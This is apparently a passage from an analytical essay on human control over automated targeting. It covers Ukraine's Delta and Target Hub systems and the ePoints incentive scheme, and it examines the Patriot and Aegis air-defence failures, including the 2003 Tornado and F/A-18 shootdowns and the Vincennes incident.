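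Despite Kropyva's popularity, soldiers have to use several programs on different devices rather than a single system. Developers of other programs try to make them work with Kropyva because everybody has it, but they have no agreed standard for doing so. *Сучасний стан автоматизованих систем управління вогнем артилерійських установок* (Rubel and Hrytsiuk, 2025), a review of automated fire control, cites a study which found that Ukraine's missile and artillery forces lacked a complete automated fire-control system.

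KRIP-A is one of the newer projects meant to fill the gap. Command posts use it to plan fire missions and send them to the guns, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026). Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Automated Artillery Fire Control System Based on KRIP-A System* adds that it can aim the gun automatically and that its developers have tested it on the Ukrainian Bohdana howitzer. Crews used to aim by hand. The command post still chooses the target.

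In June 2026 the airborne 7th Rapid Response Corps announced Prometheus, a system that coordinates firing units and tracks their ammunition use. The taxi comparison left out ammunition tracking. The corps' artillery chief, Colonel Vitalii Serdiuk, said in *“Prometheus” brings firepower* (2026) that the system helps commanders assess the situation and make decisions more quickly, which leaves the decision with the commander.

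The government wants all these programs to share data through Delta. Defence Minister Denys Shmyhal announced in August 2025 that Delta would become "the only source for all data exchange" in the armed forces, Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU*. Soldiers can already load Delta data into Kropyva, so a gunner might keep his familiar tablet and calculator but receive targets from a much wider network than his own battalion.

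## Delta: a shared target record and local authority to strike

Delta started as a map on which soldiers marked what they had seen, and the map is still its main feature. Delta had about 50 registered users when Russia invaded in February 2022, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war*, and now has more than 200,000. On 6 August 2025 Shmyhal ordered its use at every level of command.

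### The record behind a marker

Clicking on a marker in Delta opens a record of the object. According to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a late 2024 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the record includes a classification, an image and details of the source, so that a user can contact whoever reported the object. It also keeps the time and earlier sightings. In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) describe an officer opening the record of a Russian howitzer. The record listed when soldiers first saw the gun, how many times they had attacked it and which units had tried. The next unit can therefore avoid wasting a drone on a wreck or repeating an attack that failed.

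An officer using Delta can look at the image and ask the observer about it, so he is better able to question the report than a fire direction officer who has only a radio call.

A shared record can also spread mistakes. TechRadar reports that inaccurate entries piled up on the early map because nobody verified them well enough, and commanders could not tell which Russian positions were real. Soldiers reported about 600,000 enemy objects a month in late 2024, according to CSIS, and Delta never deletes data. By mid-2026, soldiers were adding more than 8 million objects a month, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. A howitzer that moved last week may still have a marker at its old position, so anyone who wants to shoot at it has to check when it was last seen.

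Four parts of Delta matter most for choosing targets and shooters:

- Vezha ("tower") carries live video from drones and lets each user choose which feeds to watch.
- Avengers is a computer-vision program that searches those feeds for vehicles and weapons.
- Target Hub is a module for planning fire missions, in which units create targets, rank them and share them.
- Mission Control is a schedule of drone flights. Crews enter the time, place and purpose of each flight, which helps them avoid jamming one another. Since early 2026 they have also used it to report results, in place of two paper forms.

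The ministry is also adding a language model. In August 2026, Méheut and Konovalova reported that commanders would soon test SPECTR, a chatbot linked to Delta, when planning attacks. The accounts below describe target assignment without it.

### Who chooses the shooter

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes Target Hub as a tool for creating and assigning targets (*DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions*). The tool also shows which targets other units are already handling. Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command* describes users assigning targets to the units that will attack them. In both descriptions, a person makes the assignment.

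Later accounts are less consistent about whether the operator or the software chooses the unit. The 8th Corps of Ukraine's Air Assault Forces, which tried the module in combat, said that an operator sees a target, determines which unit can hit it and with what, and sends the command. LB.ua's *8 корпус ДШВ запровадив цифровий сервіс Target Hub для миттєвого знищення окупантів* (2026) relays this statement but then lists assigning units among the module's functions. Obozrevatel's *8 корпус ДШВ первым в ВСУ превратил уничтожение врага в цифровой сервис* says that Target Hub automatically helps to determine who should attack. According to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026), Delta displays which friendly units are available to hit the target, and a command can then go to one of them.

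Target Hub probably lists available shooters, and a person assigns one. The corps describes its own operators making the assignment, and the claims that it is automatic appear only in journalists' summaries.

Target Hub's method for deciding which units are available is not public. It might use range, ammunition, the unit's current task or only the unit's last report. The corps also uses the taxi comparison, and if the nearest unit appears first on the list, an operator with two minutes will probably pick it most of the time, even when another unit has a better weapon for the job. A unit that forgot to update its status may not appear, and an operator who relies on the list has no reason to call it.

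### One vehicle, from alert to strike

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor, spent six months with the American command that supports Ukraine. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, he follows one target through Delta.

An operator's Vezha screen shows thirty live feeds, chosen by unit and location from a much larger number. Some come from neighbouring units. Avengers detects a probable vehicle in another crew's video, and an alert flashes beside that feed.

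A human user then looks at the video and classifies the object as specifically as the evidence allows, giving it a label such as "car", "howitzer" or "personnel" and marking it as friendly, enemy or unknown. The user publishes the object to a map layer, where it appears with its coordinates, the time, an image, the source and the user's name or handle. Everyone with access to that layer can see it immediately, and intelligence analysts may keep refining the classification.

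The vehicle is inside the unit's area and another weapon can reach it. The local commander has already delegated the authority to attack, so nobody has to ask a higher headquarters. The attacking crew can use secure chat to ask the crew that found the vehicle whether it is still moving.

The limit on classification is an important safeguard. A reviewer who had to either label an alert "enemy vehicle" or delete it might guess, and everyone after him would take the guess as fact. The label "car, unknown" leaves the question open for the next person. But a commander in a hurry may assume that somebody has confirmed everything on the layer. Andreasen writes that the commander can engage a "valid target" but does not explain who establishes that it is valid or how much evidence this takes.

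He watched parts of this process himself, but he is also an advocate who wants the US Army to license Delta now. He does not claim to have seen this particular vehicle attacked, so the scene may combine several occasions. He gives no figures for how often a reviewer mislabels an object or a crew hits the wrong one, but he wants American units to train with decoys, outdated tracks and conflicting classifications, which suggests he expects such problems.

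Méheut and Konovalova saw something similar at the command post of a Ukrainian assault regiment. Software drew coloured frames on drone video, with green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where it was hard to tell them apart. A frame flashed red around a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and Delta placed a marker that nearby units could see. Within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams in two other units.

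In this case a person entered the target and a person chose who should try next. It is unclear from the article whether the duty officer could order the strike on his own authority or relied on that of the regiment's commander, who was in the room.

### Seventy percent of what?

UNITED24 Media reports that in October 2025 Shmyhal, by then citing results from the whole force, said automatic detection identified 70 percent of unique enemy equipment units in an average of 2.2 seconds. Andreasen attributes the same figures to the ministry and explains that the 70 percent refers to equipment visible in the video that Avengers processes.

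Avengers finds 70 percent of the Russian vehicles in the videos, but that figure doesn't measure how many of its alerts are wrong. Suppose the videos show 100 Russian vehicles and Avengers finds 70. If it also flags 30 tractors and old wrecks by mistake, 30 percent of its alerts are wrong, and if it flags 210, the share rises to 75 percent. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* calls the figure "70% accuracy", which could lead a reader to think that seven out of ten alerts are right.

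The person who classifies each alert can remove the tractors, but the 30 missed vehicles will go unnoticed unless somebody is also watching the video. Crews may watch less carefully once they trust the alerts. Shmyhal added that night detection was still in development. The 2.2 seconds for detecting an item don't include the time a person needs to check it.

The ministry's strike figures need similar care, because they count different things.

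| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Over 2,000 a day | Targets whose destruction Delta supported |
| August to October 2025 | Over 130,000 in two months | Targets verified as hit |
| June 2026 | 200,218, or more than 6,600 a day | Confirmed drone strikes on people, vehicles, weapons and shelters, plus enemy drones shot down |
| Up to 1 October 2026 | Over 3 million | Strike missions recorded in Mission Control |

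The first figure comes from Shmyhal's announcement in UNN's *Defense Forces to receive DELTA combat digital ecosystem*, and the second from Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit* (2025). The two roughly agree, since 130,000 targets in two months is a little over 2,100 a day. The figure of 3 million missions comes from LB.ua's *В українській системі DELTA зафіксували понад 3 млн місій* (2026), and some of those missions may not have hit their targets.

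Some of the growth reflects better record-keeping rather than more fighting. Soldiers entered about 196,000 mission results a month at the start of 2026 and more than 1.8 million in September, a ninefold increase, while Mission Control was replacing paper reports. These figures don't show how many targets Avengers found first or how many an operator assigned through Target Hub. They also include strikes in which a crew spotted a truck itself, hit it and then uploaded the video.

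### The 8th Corps trial

On 30 March 2026, the 8th Corps announced on Facebook that it was using Target Hub. Soldiers in the corps, which commands the "Kursk" group of forces in north-eastern Ukraine, had tried the module in combat for two months. Developers from the defence ministry worked alongside the corps' staff and changed the software as soldiers commented on it. Obozrevatel dates these refinements to January and February 2026 and the wider rollout to March, with completion planned for April.

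Before the trial, a soldier who found a target he could not hit himself had to write a request, get it agreed, pass it up the chain of command and wait. Target Hub cut the process to minutes. The corps said it had sometimes taken up to three days, by which time the target might have gone.

These figures come from the unit itself and compare the longest waits before the trial with the normal process after it. The corps did not publish the number of missions or the average wait in either period. Its commander, Colonel Dmytro Voloshyn, called the three days "notional". The figure applies only to targets that one unit found and another had to attack. There may have been little delay to remove when a battery could hit targets its own drone had found.

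The defence ministry had made nearly the same claim for Delta as a whole four months earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, told Jake Epstein of Business Insider that before Delta the average time from detecting a target to relaying the data for a strike might be as much as 72 hours, and that Delta had cut it to about two minutes. Low (2025) reposted the interview in *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes*.

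It is unclear from the wording whether 72 hours was the average or the maximum. The two minutes can't include the whole strike, although the opening of Epstein's article suggests that they often do. Myronenko says a small attack drone needs at least three minutes to reach its target, and a howitzer crew needs a few minutes to fire after receiving the command. Longer-range weapons may need hours of preparation.

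The dates are also hard to reconcile. Myronenko said in November 2025 that Delta had already replaced the 72-hour wait and that about 90 percent of combat units actively used Delta. Yet the 8th Corps described three-day waits as the procedure that Target Hub replaced in early 2026. The corps may have repeated a familiar official figure, but if its account is accurate, soldiers could see a target on Delta within minutes and still wait days for permission to attack it.

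### Where the three days went

Typing and sending messages cannot account for much of a three-day delay. If a request passed through five headquarters and each spent ten minutes reading and retyping it, that would take 50 of the 4,320 minutes in three days, or about 1 percent. For most of the remaining time, the request would have been waiting for somebody to deal with it.

Units that did not need anyone else's approval were much faster even before Delta. A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that firing the first artillery rounds after a report of an enemy position once took at least 20 minutes and now takes three to five. Claims about GIS Arta's speed also usually start from 20 minutes. The battalion's improvement is large but measured in minutes, and better software and practice could plausibly explain it.

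Central review also delayed intelligence reports. NDTV's *How Ukraine's Satellite Intelligence Move Is Saving Money, Time, Lives* reports that a Ukrainian fighter told The Wall Street Journal that target information from human sources took at least two days to review. Euromaidan Press links the 8th Corps' old delays to a command habit inherited from the Soviet army. Several people in the military had told its reporters that junior officers feared punishment for going against a superior.

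Target Hub could show the 8th Corps which battery was free, but a commander had to authorize operators to send commands without first writing a request and waiting for approval. The time saved therefore depended on both the software and the change in engagement authority. The corps changed both at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The new authority need not belong to a junior officer. Target Hub runs in the corps' main command post, its Joint Fire Support Centre and subordinate units. An operator at corps level may be able to give a target directly to a brigade's guns, which would shorten the route but keep the decision at a high level. In Andreasen's account, the commander responsible for the ground, or someone he has authorised, makes the decision. Higher headquarters still set priorities, boundaries and restrictions. They can also follow events on the same map and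 redirect a unit.

However, watching the map gives a headquarters a much weaker check than approving each request. A paper request went no further until an officer dealt with it. If the first shells land three to five minutes after the report, an officer who wants to prevent the strike has to notice its marker among many others, see a problem and reach the right person in time. It is not publicly known whether Target Hub ever holds a mission for clearance, as AFATDS does.

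The old approvals may have been a weak safeguard. An officer reviewing a two-day-old report about a truck could not know whether the truck was still there or who was now beside it. A local commander with live video can check both. But the higher headquarters might have known that a reconnaissance team was hiding nearby, and the local commander may not. The corps has not published a comparison of wrong or duplicated strikes before and after the change, which it would need to judge the change properly.

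Target Hub makes strikes easier to investigate afterwards. Obozrevatel reports that it records each target, the unit that attacked it, the time and the result, which paper and telephone calls rarely did. A commander can use those records to withdraw authority from an operator who misuses it.

Foreign armies that want Delta will have to decide for themselves who may order a strike. Andreasen describes an exercise in Germany in which a Ukrainian platoon-sized group stopped an American armoured brigade. He credits Delta, but also experienced crews who talked directly to one another and already had permission to act, so the result does not show how much Delta would help a brigade without such crews. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* that Germany agreed to this in November 2026. It will adapt the system for its own forces and will not receive Ukraine's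 combat data. The German army's rules on who may order a strike will stay the same unless it changes them separately.

### Points as guidance from the centre

Ukraine's government also influences local commanders without approving each strike. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also called ePoints, units upload videos of their hits. Analysts in Kyiv check the videos and award points according to the target, and the units spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online shop. Between January and late April 2026, the scheme supplied more than 181,000 items.

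BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, from mid-2025, lists 40 points for destroying a tank, 20 for damaging one and up to 50 for a multiple rocket launcher. The reward for killing a soldier had recently risen from 2 points to 6. By November 2025 it was 12, with 25 for a drone operator and 120 for using a drone to capture a soldier, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025). Published values sometimes conflict. A drone commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) in August that a tank was worth only 8 points. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that the current values are secret.

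Ukraine's cabinet agrees on the point values, so they are a form of commander's guidance from the highest level. They resemble the target values in the assignment formula, but no account suggests that Target Hub uses them to rank targets. Instead, they influence which targets drone crews choose, and only if the crews want the points. TACFIRE, by contrast, moved a priority target to the front of the queue whether or not the fire direction officer cared about it.

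The government can change a crew's best choice of target by changing the points for one type of target. Suppose a crew with one drone has a 60 percent chance of killing a nearby soldier worth 6 points and a 15 percent chance of destroying a tank worth 40. The crew can expect 3.6 points from attacking the soldier and 6 from attacking the tank, so the tank is the better target. If the government raises the soldier's value to 12 points, the crew can expect 7.2 points from attacking the soldier, which makes the soldier the better target.

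Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme and later became defence minister, says that units respond in this way. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills*, he claimed that the increase from 2 points to 6 had doubled the number of enemies killed within a month. Officials told The Guardian that participating drone teams killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, and that this was partly due to the increase to 12 points.

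Both claims have other possible explanations. The number of units in the competition rose from 95 in August to 400, so more teams were reporting casualties. The Russians had also changed their tactics. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency that runs the shop, told The Washington Post that the government raised the reward because Russia was pulling back its vehicles and sending small groups of infantry forward. Drone crews would have met more infantry and fewer tanks even if the points had stayed the same.

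Some evidence comes from outside the government. In a Business Insider report that Low (2026) reposted in *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets*, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says that units used to concentrate on what was in front of them. She thinks the scheme now encourages them to attack harder targets, such as barracks and trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, agrees. Neither counts targets before and after a change in points, and longer-range drones arrived over the same period.

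The points can also discourage the cooperation that Target Hub needs. If only the unit that makes the hit gets points, a crew that finds a howitzer has a reason to save it for its own next drone instead of publishing the target. The government has tried to correct this by rewarding reconnaissance units as well. Fedorov calls this "Uber targeting", where one unit drops a pin on the map and another unit's drone hits the target. In October 2025 the ministry also introduced incentives for reporting targets more than 20 kilometres from the front.

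A soldier named Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. He said that some attacked vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. Delta's record would show that a vehicle was out of action both to an honest commander and to a crew looking for an easy target. Whether the crew earns points for such a strike depends on the analysts in Kyiv, who award different numbers of points for a hit and a kill.

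The scheme also favours results that a camera can record. According to The Washington Post, a unit must supply at least two supporting videos to earn points for killing a soldier. Keeping Russian infantry in their trenches while Ukrainian troops withdraw may be more valuable than destroying a truck, but it gives an artillery battery little to film. The military analyst Michael Kofman also doubts that killing infantry is enough to win the war.

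Commanders can overrule the points incentive. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, told The Guardian that his crews sometimes have orders to attack low-scoring targets in support of a battle, and that the task comes before the points. Another commander said that the competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. Achilles is among the top-scoring units, so Fedorenko has reason to play down the influence of points, but a commander who ignored orders so that he could collect points would probably soon lose his post.

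Points are least useful in the last seconds of an attack. The Washington Post describes a video from April 2026, submitted for points, in which a Russian soldier sees the drone, throws his hands above his head and starts to run before the picture cuts out. The newspaper describes him as panicking, but raised hands can also mean surrender, and the law of war forbids attacking a soldier who clearly surrenders. Only the pilot was watching closely enough to judge which it was in time to turn the drone away.

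## Air defence: a veto with seconds to use it

Holding an artillery mission for a few minutes may mean losing the target, but an air-defence crew that waits too long may itself be hit. Short-range systems that protect ships and bases engage targets up to about 15 kilometres away. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers that distance in about 44 seconds, and one five times as fast covers it in about nine. In that time the defenders have to detect the missile, recognise it and get an interceptor to it.

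Armies and navies therefore automated more of the work in air defence than in artillery. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems. Many of the short-range ones reportedly take about six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to engaging it. Much of the data comes from manufacturers and the trade press, but even three times as long would leave a person little time to think.

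Several launchers may also be able to reach the same missile. Suppose three missiles approach a base with three launchers, each of which can fire once with an 80 percent chance of a hit. If every launcher fires at the nearest missile, about two missiles get through on average. If each launcher takes a different missile, the average falls to 0.6. Three crews could divide the targets by radio if they had a few minutes, but a computer that controls all three launchers can assign them immediately.

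### Threat evaluation and weapon assignment

Air-defence software pairs weapons with targets in two steps. Threat evaluation determines which objects in the sky are dangerous and how urgent each one is. Weapon assignment then chooses which launcher fires at which object. This second step is the weapon-target assignment problem again, with the danger a missile poses replacing the target's value.

In the first step, as Bode and Watts describe it, the radar measures an object's path and speed, and the system compares them with engagement zones drawn up around the known routes of civilian and friendly aircraft. Many systems also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The operators consult their rules of engagement, which define when they may fire. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them by criteria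 people set beforehand.

If the computer classifies a friendly jet as a missile in the first step, it will look for the best launcher to use against the jet in the second. Artillery software can make the same mistake, but an observer has usually seen the target and described it. An air-defence crew often has only the on-screen symbol that the computer chose.

### How much Aegis and Patriot do unasked

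Aegis links a warship's radar and weapons through one set of computers, and the current radar can reportedly track more than a hundred targets at once. People decide in advance where the system may engage and what behaviour counts as a threat. The conditions that Aegis ships use are not public, but a crew might, for example, allow automatic fire only at small, fast objects flying low and straight towards the ship. The crew also chooses how much the system does without approval. In manual operation, a person authorises each launch. In automatic operation, which Aegis allows in certain circumstances, the system fires at anything that meets the conditions unless a person stops it.

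Patriot, the US Army's land-based system, has a sharper division between its modes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years when he described these modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that in semi-automatic mode the computer helps to track and classify objects, but the system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts the engagement. In either mode the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

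In automatic mode, operators could do little to influence an engagement except stop it. Patriot's designers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

Ballistic missiles changed the Army's mind about automatic mode, because they arrive too fast, and intercepting them is too complicated, for an operator to direct each step. Crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army left the war with great confidence in it. The official success rates were 79 percent over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel, but Bode and Watts cite a congressional inquiry that put the figure below 9 percent.

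Bode and Watts think the difference between the modes can disappear in practice. If an operator has to approve a launch within a few seconds, with no time to check anything, the operator's approval is worth about as much as a veto.

### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both airmen. The aircraft was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun to descend towards its base in Kuwait. Official reports use Greenwich time and so date the loss to 22 March.

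The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs what the battery's crew saw. They were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

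The crew had a little time and the authority to hold fire, but almost no information that would have led them to. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what other aircraft were flying.

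The British board of inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without its normal links, not that the missile launched itself. According to the published summary, the crew launched it, which sounds like semi-automatic mode, but Hawley blames both 2003 losses on the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

The board criticised the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending jet fitted them. It wanted narrower criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. But narrower criteria may exclude a real missile that flies a little slower than expected.

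The board also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if it had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed them.

US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but thought the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft.

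### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired at anything. They adopted a third arrangement, leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Patriot does not fire | Whether to authorise each engagement |
| Automatic, launchers ready | Patriot fires at what it classifies as a target | Whether to halt the engagement in time |
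| Automatic, launchers on standby | Patriot cannot fire | When to make the launchers ready, which lets Patriot fire |

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer supervising engagements at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. The director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot what it meant.

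The interceptor switched on its seeker to find the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly, The Register (2004) reported. Hawley does not believe the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft, because the system had identified the target to them as a missile. He gives no figure for how long they had.

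An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the reprimand was undeserved, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board may well be right that somebody could have spotted the mistake, but the director would first have had to realise that his order had started an attack.

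The standby arrangement was meant to make the system wait for a person, as an intervention point in artillery software does. It failed because the person did not know what he was approving. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once an army fields a weapon. The commanders in Iraq changed the launchers' status within days, but they could not redesign the automatic mode, and their improvised safeguard depended on everyone remembering how that mode interacted with the launchers' status.

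The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then took away their engagement authority, so they could fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission, so in Hawley's view the decision removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so this was never tested. The Air Force still held engagement authority in 2017.

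### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But it also fired at two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were mistakes.

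The board pointed to the number of friendly aircraft as one reason. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many sorties, even a low error rate could make many of Patriot's alarms false. If Patriot mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third would be false. At one mistake per 1,000 sorties, 41 of every 50 alarms would be false.

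The IFF should have removed most of these errors, but it performed very poorly. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, since the same fault had shown up in many training exercises. It also found that a battery could be "very much alone", because the different air-defence systems did not share and match their tracks as well as people assumed. It criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation as suited to a heavy missile attack but not to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

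### Vigilance and training

More control helps only if operators can use it, and Hawley doubts they can. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews alert for "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that people are very bad at watching a system closely for hours while nothing happens, and that when something does go wrong, they need time to work out what the system has been doing before they can step in.

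The Army had made this worse after the 1991 war by cutting both the experience of its Patriot crews and their training, as if a more automatic system could be run by less skilled people. Bode and Watts cite an account in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire at the Tornado. The Army's own inquiry criticised "rote drills". A crew could pass these by following the procedure correctly, without ever having to decide that the computer was wrong.

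Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in. He wants crews to practise difficult cases and learn from experience when to trust the system. Crews need to intervene in extreme situations, which are hard to train for even with good simulators.

Hawley had an interest in this conclusion, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the British inquiry and the Army's also faulted the training. Hawley does not measure how many mistakes better training would prevent.

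The Army added more oversight of engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and crews still moved on to other posts before they became fully proficient. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 kept happening in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

He does not want to abolish automatic operation, because operators who insisted on checking each missile in a large ballistic salvo could be overwhelmed. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly argues that when ships defend themselves at superhuman speed, having a person in the loop can make the result worse.

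### Four minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's commander, Captain Rogers, had longer to decide than the Patriot crew in Kuwait. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and he decided to fire at 10:51.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter joining the battle. They radioed warnings and took the lack of reply as a sign of hostile intent, although the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to those channels.

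Then somebody told Captain Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Aegis correctly showed it climbing. The mistake may have come from a change of track number. Aegis had first assigned the airliner 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 to match the number another American ship was using. The old number went to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who still looked up 4474 would have seen an aircraft descending. The officer responsible for air defence could have caught the error by checking the display, but did not.

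A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, received the same radar data. Her captain did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. The Sides had no Aegis, so it is hard to blame the outcome on a lack of technology. But she does not seem to have been in the gunfight, so her crew may have had more attention to spare.

The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system could not tell one type of aircraft from another and left that to people. The investigators thought combat stress had probably played a significant part. A recent attack had also shown the danger of waiting too long. In May 1987 the captain of the USS Stark held his fire against an Iraqi jet, which then hit his ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy loosened its rules of engagement afterwards.

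The Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew overlooked a correct reading, so a person's decision is not always safer than a computer's. Bode and Watts object to blaming the Vincennes incident on human error alone, because the system had changed the track number without the captain's knowledge and showed the crew more data than they could easily absorb under stress. The Navy seems to have partly agreed, since it spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays.

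### Has air defence lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of air defence have made minimal human control seem normal. With each upgrade, engineers gave the software a little more of the work, and operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it. Militaries went on giving operators only a few seconds and a stop button, though no government announced that this was enough. At least 89 militaries now have air-defence systems, and Bode and Watts fear that governments negotiating rules for autonomous weapons will take this level of control as their starting point.

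They set three conditions for meaningful control. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not fully meet any of these. Hawley, working inside the Army, found the same gap between policy and practice. The Pentagon required "positive human control" but never clearly defined it, and developers claimed to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

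Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that systems such as Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships at close range, seem to stay under meaningful control. They work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and allow a human override.

This is a good description of a gun shooting at a missile about to hit a ship at sea. It fits Patriot over Kuwait much less well, because thousands of friendly flights passed through the area and its criteria for identifying a missile were loose enough to include a jet. Whether the setting is narrow depends on what else is flying there, which can change in a day even if nobody modifies the system. The override is also less useful if the operator lacks the time or information to use it.

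Bode and Watts are more convincing about the weakness of human control than about its cause. They studied accidents, so their cases cannot show how often operators stop a bad engagement. Two of the cases are Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made missile shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in 2020. It is unclear which mode the missile crew used in the first case, and Bode and Watts think the Iranian crew was probably firing manually. Of the five aircraft, only the F/A-18 was clearly shot down by a missile that nobody had meant to launch.

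It is harder still to show that these practices created a norm. Bode and Watts describe the norm as unspoken, so no official statement exists to test it against. The Air Force's refusal to let Patriot units fire on their own suggests that at least one military did not accept limited human control after it had failed. But Hawley's account of how little training changed supports Bode and Watts's view that militaries treated the losses as problems to fix without rethinking the operator's job.

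### What carries over to artillery

The finding about classification criteria also applies to artillery. Patriot's criteria were wrong for Iraq, just as AFATDS settings written for open country can be wrong at the edge of a town. In both cases, the software follows the criteria people gave it. A headquarters can also forget to send a no-fire area to another headquarters, an error similar to the missing IFF codes.

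The F/A-18 shootdown is a warning for anyone who changes an artillery system's settings under pressure. An officer may think he is only preparing a battery when he is removing the last safeguard against it firing. Staffs can practise for this, and can also practise rejecting the computer's recommendation, which Patriot drills neglected.

The problem of boredom applies less to artillery, where an operator handling dozens of fire missions an hour is more likely to have too much to read than too little. The closest match to a Patriot crew is a section watching an artillery-locating radar in a quiet sector, with guns set to return fire automatically.

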